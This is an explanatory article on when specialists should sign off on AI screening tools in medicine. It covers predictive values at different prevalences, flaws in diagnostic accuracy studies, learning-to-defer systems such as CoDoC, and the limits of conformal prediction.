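# Specialist sign-off on AI screening tools, and AI that lends specialist judgment to non-specialist clinicians

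## How a screening pathway works and how a tool is tested

Screening tests people without a known diagnosis to find those who need further examination. Health services look for breast cancer with mammograms, for eye damage from diabetes with photographs of the retina, and for tuberculosis with chest X-rays. Radiologists, ophthalmologists or trained graders used to read those images. Machine-learning software can now do some or all of the reading, and developers have made similar tools for skin lesions, heart tracings and children's behaviour. Clinics often use these tools because no specialist works there.

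The first question is which of the software's classifications a specialist should confirm before anyone acts on them (specialist sign-off). The second is whether the software lets a non-specialist, such as a general practitioner, a general paediatrician, a nurse or a clinical officer, decide as well as a specialist would. The answers depend on when the software is used in a patient's care and on how carefully anyone has counted its mistakes.

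### From the test to treatment

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman has diabetes but sees well. Her general practice finds her on its register and invites her for screening, where a nurse photographs both her retinas. If a photograph is too poor for software or a human to classify (an ungradable image), the nurse takes another. If that one is also ungradable, the nurse refers her to someone who can examine the eye directly. When the photograph is usable, the software classifies it as positive or negative. Some products can also return an indeterminate result, which means that they cannot classify the case reliably.

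The next step varies widely. The practice can hold every result until an ophthalmologist has looked at the photograph. It can send the ophthalmologist only the positives, or only the cases on which the software defers, meaning that it gives no answer and passes the case to a human. It can also do without the ophthalmologist's sign-off, in which case the nurse books an eye-clinic appointment for a patient with a positive result and tells a patient with a negative one to come back at the next round.

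Doing without the signature on positive results is less drastic than it sounds, because an ophthalmologist still examines the woman before anyone treats her. *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide from the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO), describes screening as a series of steps that runs from finding eligible people through invitation, testing and referral to diagnosis, treatment and the reporting of outcomes. Diagnosis is a separate step from testing. Wilson and Jungner, whose 1968 principles still shape screening policy, wrote that "a screening test is not intended to be diagnostic". If the software was wrong, the woman has lost an afternoon, but for some people the harm is greater. WHO notes that anxiety and poor sleep after a false alarm can last three years or longer, and that the follow-up investigations have complications of their own.

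If the software wrongly clears a woman, nobody examines her unless a specialist also reads some of the negatives. She may ignore later symptoms because her result was normal. Many programmes can still catch the disease at a later screening. WHO's short guide to cancer screening (2022) describes a cycle in which people with a normal result return after an agreed interval, such as two years. That helps if the disease progresses slowly enough for treatment to wait until the next test.

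When a non-specialist also makes the diagnosis, no specialist checks positive results afterwards to catch the false ones. This happens when a general practitioner starts treatment on the software's classification, or when a paediatrician uses it to tell parents that their child is autistic. The same error rate then does more harm, so a tool accurate enough for referrals may not be accurate enough for treatment decisions.

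### Counting the errors

Suppose a tool with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, so it flags 87 of the 100 and misses 13. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool clears, so it clears 819 of the 900 and falsely flags the other 81.

A patient who tests positive wants to know how likely the result is to be correct. This is the positive predictive value, and here it is 87 out of 168 positives, or about 52%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, which here is 819 out of 832, or about 98%.

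Now take the same tool to a population in which only 2% have the disease.

| Out of 1,000 people | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 87 | 17 |
| Missed | 13 | 3 |
| Without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 81 | 88 |
| Correctly cleared | 819 | 892 |
| Positive results that are correct | about 52% | about 16% |
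| Negative results that are correct | about 98% | over 99% |

Roughly five in six positives are now wrong, even though the tool is the same, because there is less disease to find and there are more healthy people to flag by mistake. A general practitioner can therefore learn little about what a positive result means in her own surgery from a figure measured in a hospital clinic, where disease is common. The specialist's workload also falls by less than the disease does. The second population has a fifth of the disease, but a specialist who checks every positive still has about 105 cases to look at, compared with 168 in the first.

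High negative predictive values deserve some suspicion. At 2% prevalence, a "test" that cleared everybody without looking would be right 98% of the time.

Most tools of this kind compute a score and call it positive above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. As WHO explains, some programmes pick a sensitive threshold and then put all the positives through a second test with high specificity. Specialist sign-off on positives is one such second test. If an ophthalmologist reviews the 168 positives from the first population, upholding 95% of the true ones and rejecting 95% of the false ones, 87 positives remain, of which 83 are correct. The positive predictive value rises from 52% to about 95%. But the review also wrongly rejects four people with the disease, and it cannot recover the 13 whom the tool missed, because the ophthalmologist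 sees only the positives.

The calculation also assumes that the ophthalmologist judges independently of the software. If she tends to accept whatever it flags, her review removes fewer false alarms.

### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous software

The American Medical Association's (AMA) *CPT Appendix S* classifies AI software by how much of the work it does by itself. The appendix is part of Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set American physicians use to report their services for payment. The panel in charge of the code set revised the definitions in May 2026. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, applicants and reviewers had trouble telling the classes apart, especially assistive and augmentative, and physicians wanted to know when they had to interpret a result themselves and when it could stand alone. The code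 set had one AI-classified code in 2021, and the panel has now accepted 43.

The revised classes divide the work as follows.

| Class | What the software produces | What it leaves to the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no score, classification or conclusion | Interpreting the data and writing the report |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as an index or risk score, with no conclusion | Deciding what the measure means for this patient |
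| Autonomous, Level I | An interpretation with a recommended diagnosis or course of action | Accepting or rejecting the recommendation |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation for management that goes ahead unless someone stops it | A reasonable opportunity to stop it beforehand, for instance after an alert |
| Autonomous, Level III | An interpretation, followed by management that starts automatically | Oversight, typically across several interventions, and stepping in where needed |

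An augmentative output has to be more than a sum or an average of its inputs. Its developer has to validate it against a measure already in clinical use or, if none exists, show that it affects how physicians manage patients. The AMA's older *Appendix S* (2025) gave as an example the non-invasive estimate of coronary fractional flow reserve, which indicates how badly a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. It also required a physician's interpretation and report for every augmentative service. The new definition is looser and allows the output to be, for example, one item in an ordinary consultation or one factor in planning an operation.

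"Autonomous" is a slightly misleading word for Level I, since a person must accept or reject every recommendation at that level. The AMA uses "automatically" only to describe how the algorithm gets from input to output. The definition of the assistive class is also ambiguous, because it now excludes anything that derives a score or a classification but allows output phrased as "risk for" or "suggestive of" a condition. The 2025 edition's example of assistive software was a risk assessment from an electrocardiogram, and it is unclear which class that belongs to now.

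The bigger limitation for specialist sign-off is that the AMA's classes specify how much a human has to do but not that person's specialty. The definitions refer throughout to a "physician or other qualified health care professional", so a general practitioner who accepts a Level I recommendation satisfies the definition as well as an ophthalmologist does. The classes are also a tool for describing billable services, and legal duties to sign come from other sources.

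### What "specialist-level" means

To show that software performs at specialist level, researchers have to test both the software and some specialists on the same patients and compare their answers with the truth. Because the truth is hard to establish, researchers use a reference standard, the best available determination of who has the disease. For a suspected cancer, that might be a biopsy, or some years of follow-up for people who never had one. Autism has no laboratory test, so the standard is the judgement of experienced clinicians.

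The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains how to choose what to compare a new test against. The guidance is non-binding and older than any of the current software, but its statistical advice still applies. A study should use a reference standard if one exists. If using it on everyone is impractical, the study can use it on a subset of patients and correct the estimates for that. If no reference standard exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one, provided that it works independently of the new test's results and ideally before the study starts. Otherwise, the developer can report only how often the test agrees with some other method, and should not use the terms sensitivity and specificity.

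The last case is more common than it looks. Suppose a study compares software with the readings of a single ophthalmologist and treats her as correct. Software that matched all her readings, including her mistakes, would score 100%, while more accurate software would lose marks wherever it was right and she was wrong. FDA states that when a new test agrees poorly with the one it is compared to, no statistical method can show whether the new test is better or worse. Using a panel of three readers removes some individual mistakes but not the errors that all three share.

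Sample size also matters, specifically the number of people in the study who had the disease. In FDA's worked example, a test finds 44 of 51 affected people among 220 subjects. The estimated sensitivity is 86.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74.3% to 93.2%, wide enough to include both a mediocre tool and a very good one.

When a disease is rare, a study has to test thousands of people to find a few dozen cases. Researchers therefore often begin with stored images whose diagnosis they already have. They can run software over an archive in days and choose a sample with a high proportion of disease. But if the archive holds mostly people who are plainly healthy or plainly sick, the software is tested on few difficult cases and its measured accuracy is too high (spectrum bias). *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, warns that developers'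 own collections may contain too many obvious cases and too many images taken under ideal conditions. An earlier survey of AI accuracy studies, *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (2022), found a high risk of bias from patient selection in 26.7% of them, and in 35% of those that used photographic images.

Stored data also make it easy to tune a tool on the same cases later used to test it. Researchers can avoid this by setting the threshold in advance and testing the tool on patients whose data were not used to develop it, but they do not always do so. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a 2025 review, found many studies that did not specify a separate test set. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 13 studies, found three simulation studies that had not set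 the threshold in advance.

A prospective study enrols patients as they arrive and tests them with the clinic's own staff and equipment. It includes the blurred photographs and can record what the nurse does when the software gives no answer. FDA recommends testing the final version of the device, on several units, with users across the expected range of expertise. Including that range of users is essential for a tool meant for non-specialists, because accuracy on images taken by a hospital photographer is weak evidence of accuracy on images taken by a nurse between appointments. Even a good prospective result may no longer hold after the clinic buys a new camera or the developer updates the software, which is why the tuberculosis review calls for local checks before large-scale use.

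Accuracy is only the first thing to establish about a tool. Radiology researchers sort evidence using a scale that Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, applied it to the evidence on 173 commercial products. The scale has six levels: the lowest two cover technical performance and accuracy, the next three cover clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes, and the highest covers costs and effects for society. A tool can do well at a low level and have no effect at a higher one. If a general practitioner already refers everyone with a suspicious mole, accurate software will not change those decisions. Even when it does change a decision, the patient's health will not improve if she cannot get to the hospital.

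Finding more disease is sometimes of doubtful value. WHO cites a British estimate that for every 1,000 women aged 50 to 70 invited to breast screening every three years, 4 are saved from dying of breast cancer and 13 are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them. An accuracy study counts finding any of these 17 cancers as a correct detection, including the 13 harmless ones.

For a long time, there was little published evidence on AI radiology products. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 products on the European market. A 2023 review, *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection*, found independent peer-reviewed publications for seven of 21 products. Most of that evidence concerned whether clinicians changed their diagnosis when using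 the software, and none of it showed that patients did better.

### Three flaws in accuracy studies

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added 18 new or modified items to an older reporting checklist, including how the researchers handled their data and evaluated the software. People who review such studies can use QUADAS-3, which came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers first define the ideal trial for their question and then judge the risk of bias in how each real study selected participants, used the test, determined who had the disease and analyzed the results. Three flaws in particular can make a mediocre tool look excellent in these studies.

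**Leaving out the unclear cases.** Suppose a different tool is tested on the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. It gives an indeterminate result for 20 people with the disease and 80 without. Among the remaining 900, it flags 74 of the 80 with the disease and clears 770 of the 820 without. If the researchers drop the indeterminate results, they can report a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 94%. If they count them as negative, sensitivity falls to 74%. If they count them as positive, sensitivity is 94% but specificity drops to 86%.

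FDA says that discarding such results will probably bias the estimates, and suggests as one option that developers report both of the other pairs. Which pair is closer to the truth depends on the clinic. If every indeterminate case goes to a specialist, counting them as positive is about right, though the referrals add to the workload. If a nurse takes "no result" to mean "no problem", the 74% is the more accurate figure. A stricter convention is to count each indeterminate result as an error, and the EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* illustrates this with a study of appendicitis. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (2022) checked 114 accuracy studies from one radiology journal and found that fewer than a fifth reported how they had handled indeterminate results.

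Studies tend to reserve the reference test for people the tool has flagged, because a biopsy or a full specialist examination is costly and unpleasant. In the original example, the researchers would examine only the 168 positives and never find the 13 missed cases. If they then assume that everyone with a negative result is healthy, the tool's sensitivity appears to be 100%, and its specificity still comes out at a believable 91%.

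Examining a sample of the negatives solves the problem only if the analysis accounts for the sampling. Suppose the researchers examine all the positives and a random tenth of the 832 negatives. They will find about one missed case. The ordinary formulas then give a sensitivity of about 99% and a specificity of about 50%, both badly wrong. The researchers have to count each examined negative ten times to recover the true figures.

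A related shortcut is to call in an expert only when the software and the first human reader disagree. FDA advises against using the revised figures, because this method assumes the software and the reader are right whenever they agree, and both can miss the same tumour. An unbiased estimate needs a reference standard for at least some of the cases on which they agreed.

The 2026 breast-screening meta-analysis named this kind of bias as the main limitation of its evidence, because only seven of the 13 studies had linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry, which would eventually record missed tumours. The bias takes a different form in thyroid disease. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a 2026 review, points out that studies leave out the harmless nodules under observation, because pathologists examine tissue mainly from nodules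 that surgeons have removed. This makes cancer look more common than it is, which raises the positive predictive value and lowers the negative predictive value.

FDA defines a reference standard as one that takes no account of the new test's result. Suppose a study breaks this rule by letting the specialist who makes the final diagnosis see the software's classification first. The software misclassifies 94 of the 1,000 people. If she goes along with it in about a third of those cases, 27 false alarms are recorded as confirmed disease and 4 missed patients are recorded as healthy. The software's measured sensitivity rises from 87% to 93% and its specificity from 91% to 94%, even though its classifications have not changed.

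The published table would not show this flaw, so a reader has to check whether the methods say that the reference readers worked without seeing the software's result. The flaw can also arise indirectly, when that result decides which patients get an extra test that counts towards the final diagnosis. Audits of a tool in routine use usually have this problem, because the clinicians who made the recorded diagnosis had seen the software's result. To avoid it, a second specialist has to re-read a sample of cases, including negative ones, without seeing that result.

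## Choosing which classifications a specialist should check

A screening programme can have specialists check every classification the software makes, only the positives, only the negatives, or only the uncertain ones. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025), in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*, describe how the English programme has a second human grader check every photograph in which the first saw disease or could not tell, and 10% of the rest. The UK National Screening Committee has been considering replacing the first grader with software.

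### When a check pays

Take a single classification. A check helps if the software is wrong, the reviewer corrects it and the patient is better off for the correction. It does damage if the software is right and the reviewer overturns it. Either way it uses up a specialist's time, and the patient may have to wait. A check is therefore worth making when:

> (chance that the output is wrong) × (chance that the reviewer corrects it) × (harm avoided)
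>
> is greater than
>
> (chance that the output is right) × (chance that the reviewer overturns it) × (harm done) + (cost of review and delay)

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the tool found 87 of the 100 cases and falsely flagged 81 healthy people. We now add a reviewer, an ophthalmologist who correctly identifies 95% of people with the disease and 90% of people without it. We assume for now that her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's.

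If the specialist checks the 168 positives, she removes about 73 of the 81 false alarms and loses about 4 true cases. If she checks the 832 negatives, she finds about 12 of the 13 missed cases but adds about 82 false alarms, because she misjudges a tenth of the 819 healthy people in that group.

| Whom she checks | Reviews | Cases found, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 87 | 81 |
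| Positives | 168 | 83 | 8 |
| Negatives | 832 | 99 | 163 |
| Everybody | 1,000 | 95 | 90 |

If the ophthalmologist reviews every case and has the last word, the programme is as accurate as she is, and it doesn't need the software unless the software makes her faster or changes her mind. Checking only the software's positives means referring people whom both she and the software flag, whereas checking only its negatives means referring anyone whom either of them flags.

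So which classifications she should check depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. When she checks a positive, she has a 43% chance of removing a false alarm and a 2.6% chance of rejecting someone with the disease. Leaving aside the time it takes her, checking positives does more good than harm as long as a miss is less than about 17 times as harmful as a false alarm. When she checks a negative, she has a 1.5% chance of finding a missed case and a 10% chance of creating a false alarm, so checking negatives does more good than harm only if a miss is more than about 7 times as harmful.

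When the ratio of harms is between 7 and 17, checking both groups looks worthwhile before counting the specialist's time. If the time for each review counts as a twentieth of the harm from a false alarm, the range shrinks to between 10 and 15. If it counts as a tenth, no ratio justifies checking both groups.

The English practice of re-reading 10% of the negatives has a different purpose, which is quality control. It would find only about one of the 13 missed cases here, so it barely protects the patients being screened. Macdonald and colleagues suggest raising the percentage, temporarily or permanently, when software takes over the first reading.

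There is no agreement on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, and the harm from an error varies even within one disease. Macdonald and colleagues note that confusing a healthy eye with a mildly affected one is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas classifying sight-threatening disease as healthy probably will. They therefore want developers to report which grades the software confuses with which, as well as overall sensitivity.

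The best evidence for checking only positives comes from the same field. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial products on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. Depending on the product, only 17% to 47% of the positives had disease that warranted referral, while more than 96% of the negatives were correct. Most of the missed cases were mild. Among 18,887 cases with referable disease and good visual acuity, each product missed between 5 and 24 that needed an urgent referral to ophthalmology. Checking positives would therefore correct many errors, whereas nearly all the time spent checking negatives would go to results that were already right. The amount of work saved by checking only positives depends heavily on the product, because the products flagged between 23%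 and 74% of visits.

A human check can even lower the total cost of screening. *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* modelled the cost of three ways of screening 39,006 patients in Singapore. Human graders alone cost US$77 per patient per year, software alone cost $66, and software followed by a human assessing the cases it flagged cost $62. The combination was probably cheapest because the human readers prevented some unnecessary specialist visits. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since wages, prevalence and the software's accuracy all affect it.

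### When the reviewer misses the same cases

Specialists are often less accurate on the cases that software gets wrong than on other cases, although we have so far assumed that the ophthalmologist is equally accurate on both. For example, a tumour that barely shows on a mammogram is hard for both software and radiologists to detect. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this as a partly shared blind spot.

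Suppose the ophthalmologist still recognises 95% of the disease that the software flags, but only 5 of the 13 cases that it misses. Checking the negatives now finds 5 cases instead of 12, and still adds 82 false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 16 times as harmful as a false alarm, up from 7. Checking everybody looks even worse. She reads 1,000 cases and finds 88 with the disease, one more than the software found alone, while the false alarms rise from 81 to 90.

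Her accuracy on ordinary cases would not reveal the problem. Someone has to give her and the software the same cases, compare both with a reference standard and count how often both get a case wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes this as a routine audit, but only as a concept, and does not measure shared errors in any working clinic. The paper cites no known reporting standard for clinical AI that requires this count, and predicts that repeat audits will be hardest where vendors update their software often.

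Even an audit can miss errors that the software and human graders share if its reference standard is human judgement, as it was for Rudnicka and colleagues. Most of the eyes without visible disease had been checked by only one grader, so a lesion that both the grader and the software overlooked counted as a correct negative.

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* compared experts with a fine-tuned language model on 200 cases. The experts' initial diagnosis was wrong in 38 cases. The model agreed with 10 of those wrong diagnoses and disagreed with the other 28, and it also disagreed with 14 of the 162 correct ones. A hospital that sent only the 42 disagreements to another specialist would have re-read about a fifth of the cases and caught nearly three-quarters of the experts' errors, but it would have treated the 10 other wrong diagnoses as confirmed.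 The researchers think the model used the experts' input as a reference, so the overlap might have been different if the two had worked separately.

Showing the reviewer the software's answer first can increase the overlap. Macdonald and colleagues warn that an initial grade may anchor the next grader's judgement. In the English programme, second graders do not see the first grade.

Even a reviewer who notices a mistake may leave it in place. In *EduPanel* (2026), an experiment on AI ratings of teaching videos, experts checked AI outputs containing planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors (51% of false positives and 40% of false negatives) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right. Rating teaching videos is very different from screening retinas, so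 the exact figures do not carry over. Still, catching 40% of the example's 13 missed cases would mean catching about 5, which makes the pessimistic version of the example look more realistic.

### Passing on only the uncertain cases

A single threshold on the software's score classifies every case as positive or negative, and adding a second creates a band in the middle. If scores run from 0 to 1, a programme could clear everyone below 0.2, refer everyone above 0.8, and have the software defer on the rest.

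Suppose the band contains 200 of the 1,000 people, including 25 with the disease, and 70 of the software's 94 mistakes (10 of the 13 misses and 60 of the 81 false alarms). If the ophthalmologist reviews only those 200 people, with her original accuracy, the programme finds about 96 of the 100 cases and raises just under 40 false alarms. Both results are better than if she reviewed all 1,000 people, because the software raises fewer false alarms than she does outside the band. She also does only a fifth of the work.

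The advantage depends entirely on the score identifying where mistakes are likely. If the score were unrelated to the mistakes, the 200 people in the band would be a random fifth of the total, and the programme would find 89 cases with 83 false alarms. Developers can check the score by plotting the software's error rate on the cases it answers against the share of cases it answers. In the example, the software is wrong 9.4% of the time if it answers everything and 3% of the time if it answers 80%. With a useless score, the curve would stay flat at 9.4%.

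The curve treats a miss and a false alarm as the same kind of error, and it doesn't measure how well the specialist handles the cases passed to her, which tend to be hard for people too. If she recognised only 80% of the disease in the band and cleared only 75% of the healthy people there, the programme would find 92 cases with 65 false alarms. That is still better than the software alone, but much less impressive. Deferral also doesn't catch the software's confident mistakes. In the example, 3 misses and 21 false alarms lie outside the band, so no specialist sees them before the programme acts.

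Some systems measure uncertainty separately from the score. In a Dutch mammography study by Verboom and colleagues, the software decided alone only when it was certain of its estimate, clearing women who scored below a malignancy threshold and recalling those above it. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination, as Healthcare in Europe explains. According to *AI-guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, radiologists still read 61.9% of the examinations.

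The order in which the software and the physician read a case also matters. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared two orders on chest X-rays from patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Accuracy was 86.9% when the software read first and deferred to a physician if uncertain, and 82.4% when the physician read first and turned to the software if uncertain. The software alone scored 84.7% and the physician alone 80.8%. The software could decide up to 79% of cases when it read first. But the confidence intervals for the software-first order and the software alone overlap a good deal, so the physician's contribution might be small.

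### Predicting when the specialist will do better

A programme needs to know how reliable the specialist is on the cases where the software is unsure, because the specialist might be even less reliable. If the software is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of image and the specialist 60%, deferring to the specialist lowers accuracy. In "learning to defer", developers train a model to choose between the software and the specialist, using past cases for which they have the software's output, a clinician's decision and the correct answer.

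An early version simply made deferral one more thing the model could do. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) concerned the choice of antibiotics. The model earned a reward for each prescription according to how well it turned out. If it deferred, it earned whatever the doctor's own prescription would have earned plus a small bonus:

> reward for deferring = reward for the doctor's choice + bonus

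With no bonus, deferring has no advantage when the model's choice would do as well as the doctor's. A larger bonus makes the model defer more often, until it acts only when it predicts that its choice will be clearly better than the doctor's. The researchers found that it learned to act on the cases that clinicians handled worst.

The choice of which cases to defer can also depend on the model's uncertainty. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared learning to defer with and without this information. Both versions reached an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.96 in diagnosing fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. The version with uncertainty information deferred 36% of patients, while the version without it deferred 69%.

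The best-known system is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, which Google DeepMind (2023) announced with Google Research. It works as an add-on to diagnostic software that nobody can modify, which suits medicine because regulators and vendors often forbid changes. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, set out how it works:

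1. Collect past cases with the software's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis, such as a biopsy result.
2. Estimate how scores are distributed in each of four groups: people with and without the disease, each split by whether the clinicians judged them to have it.
3. From these distributions, work out for every possible score whether the clinicians or the software would do better, after choosing how much weight to put on sensitivity and how much on specificity.
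4. Defer on new cases whose scores fall where the clinicians do better.

The second step includes some smoothing, which matters when there are few cases of disease to learn from. A cruder method tries pairs of thresholds and keeps the best. With few cases, many pairs look equally good, and the one chosen may do poorly on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small one.

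They tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months, and compared it with the usual British practice of two readers, with arbitration. At one setting, CoDoC raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, and cut human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. At another, it raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0%, but specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. The researchers call that specificity non-inferior because they had allowed for a drop of up to five points. Among these women, the second setting would find about 14 more cancers and produce about 250 more false alarms. Whether this is an improvement depends on the same ratio of harms as before.

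The tuberculosis results are more instructive because CoDoC sometimes failed. The team used chest X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka, read by radiologists and by five commercial products. With three products, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points while deferring roughly one in every three or four people to a radiologist. With the two strongest products, it did not help. The researchers then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by allowing it up to ten separate deferral bands and training it on the test cases, but there was still almost nothing to gain. The two products outperformed the radiologists so consistently that there was no range of scores in which cases were worth deferring.

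Programmes can use a few hundred local cases, or perhaps fewer, to estimate in advance whether specialists do better than the software at any level of its confidence score. If they don't, having a specialist check uncertain cases adds cost and some errors. But the test would miss any advantage specialists might have with a group that the score does not separate from other patients, such as those with an unusual scar.

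CoDoC found one such group indirectly. In women over 70, the British mammography software had much lower specificity than the human reader. CoDoC deferred more often on these women, even though it did not have their ages. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the combination still did not outperform the reader.

All these results come from simulations on past cases, and Google DeepMind wrote of "hypothetical medical settings". When CoDoC "deferred", the researchers looked up what a clinician had decided years earlier during ordinary work. Stored readings cannot show whether a radiologist who receives only the difficult third of mammograms would become more careful, more tired, or more inclined to recall everyone.

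Later work has covered more diseases but done less to settle this question. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* used a similar decision model to stage liver scarring. The software did better on early scarring and radiologists did better on cirrhosis, and combining them cut the number of scans needing a radiologist by 74% to 92%. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system in which a language model passes uncertain diagnoses to a clinician, with written reasons for and against. These reasons might help a busy clinician, but they might also make her more likely to accept the software's mistakes, which would make her opinion less useful as a check.

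*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tests a model that, for each case, either decides itself or passes the case to a radiologist, with or without the AI's output. On 324 chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, the AI alone was 92.0% accurate, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI guidance 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which has no option to show the radiologist the AI's output, also reached 92.0%. Adding that option raised accuracy to 97.5%, and the model passed 38% of cases to a human.

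This looks like a big improvement, but the dataset is small and the "radiologist" was a pooled opinion from several people. The model also did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, without the X-ray or the AI's output. It had apparently learned which reader to trust for each finding, rather than how to recognise a difficult image, so a hospital could use a written rule instead. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger datasets, but had to simulate how radiologists would respond to guidance. They also claim to be the first to test learning to defer on real medical images with human readings, which is doubtful because CoDoC used recorded readings in 2022.

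### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction approaches deferral from another direction. Instead of one diagnosis, the software gives a set of diagnoses, built so that the set contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The common version works like this:

1. Run the finished software on a fresh group of patients whose diagnosis is known (the calibration sample).
2. Note the probability that the software gave to each patient's true diagnosis, and find the value that 90% of these probabilities exceed. Suppose it is 0.3.
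3. For each new patient, list every diagnosis to which the software gives at least 0.3.

A patient with an 85% probability of disease and a 15% probability of health gets a one-item list, "disease". A patient with probabilities of 55% and 45% gets a list with both "disease" and "healthy", which is a natural signal to defer to a specialist. The method doesn't require any assumptions about how the software works or whether its probabilities are accurate, but poor software produces longer lists.

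The guarantee is an average over all patients, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that it does not extend to individual diagnoses. In a population where 10% have the disease, a method could include the right answer for every healthy person and for none of the sick, and still meet its 90% target. The target is also an average over lists of every length, so a clinician who sees a one-item list cannot conclude that it has a 90% chance of being right.

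The guarantee also requires new patients to be exchangeable with the calibration sample, which in practice means that they come from the same population. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations as "all too common". A new camera or a change in how common the disease is can break the assumption. If the lists include the right answer for 95% of healthy people and 45% of sick people, they include it for 90% of patients overall when prevalence is 10%. The overall figure falls to 70% in a hospital clinic where half the patients are sick. It rises to 94% in a general practice with 2% prevalence, although the lists still omit the right answer for more than half of the patients with the disease.

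Coverage, the share of patients whose list contains the right answer, can fall far below its target in real data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models that aimed for 90% coverage. On patients from a different dataset, coverage fell to between 22% and 25%. One model gave every one of those patients a one-item list, so a clinician would have seen no sign of doubt while about three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Ongoing checks of coverage against confirmed diagnoses would have revealed the drop quickly, which is partly why the researchers recommend conformal prediction.

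Without confirmed diagnoses, it is much harder to tell whether coverage has held up. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined several prediction tasks before and after the arrival of COVID-19. Coverage was close to 90% in validation but ranged from 12% to 100% afterwards. Statistical tests detected a change in the data for every task, but did not distinguish the tasks where coverage failed from those where it held up. A method that keeps adjusting its cut-off restored average coverage but made the lists much less informative. In a clinic, longer lists would mean more patients for the specialist to check.

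Programmes can reduce the problem if they know how their patients differ. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions* recommends resampling or reweighting the calibration sample to match the local mix of diagnoses, estimated for instance from past records. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), which is about brain scans from several hospitals, also recommends calibrating separately for each group of patients. Separate calibration leaves little data for a rare disease. In a calibration sample of 1,000 people at 2% prevalence, only 20 have the disease, and the cut-off for sick patients would depend on those 20.

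### Which diseases call for sign-off

The case for having a specialist check positives is clearest when a positive result leads straight to irreversible treatment, such as surgery or a drug with permanent side effects, because a false alarm then does far more harm. Almost any competent review is worthwhile in that situation. The case is weaker when further tests come first, as they do after a mammogram. A second look at the mammogram can spare a woman the recall and perhaps a biopsy, but the biopsy is what protects her from unnecessary surgery.

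Diagnoses that tend to last raise a similar problem. A child wrongly diagnosed with autism may carry the diagnosis for years because no laboratory test can overturn it, whereas a patient wrongly referred for eye disease usually gets a clear answer at the hospital. If a diagnosis also gives access to support, wrongly ruling it out can do lasting harm too, so the case for specialist sign-off applies to both positive and negative results.

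The rarer the condition, the more worthwhile it is to check positives and the less worthwhile it is to check negatives. At 2% prevalence, an ophthalmologist who reviews the positives removes about 79 false alarms and wrongly clears about one true case. This does more good than harm unless a miss is more than about 90 times as harmful as a false alarm. If she reviews the 895 negatives instead, she finds two or three missed cases but adds about 89 false alarms, which is justified only if a miss is at least 36 times as harmful as a false alarm.

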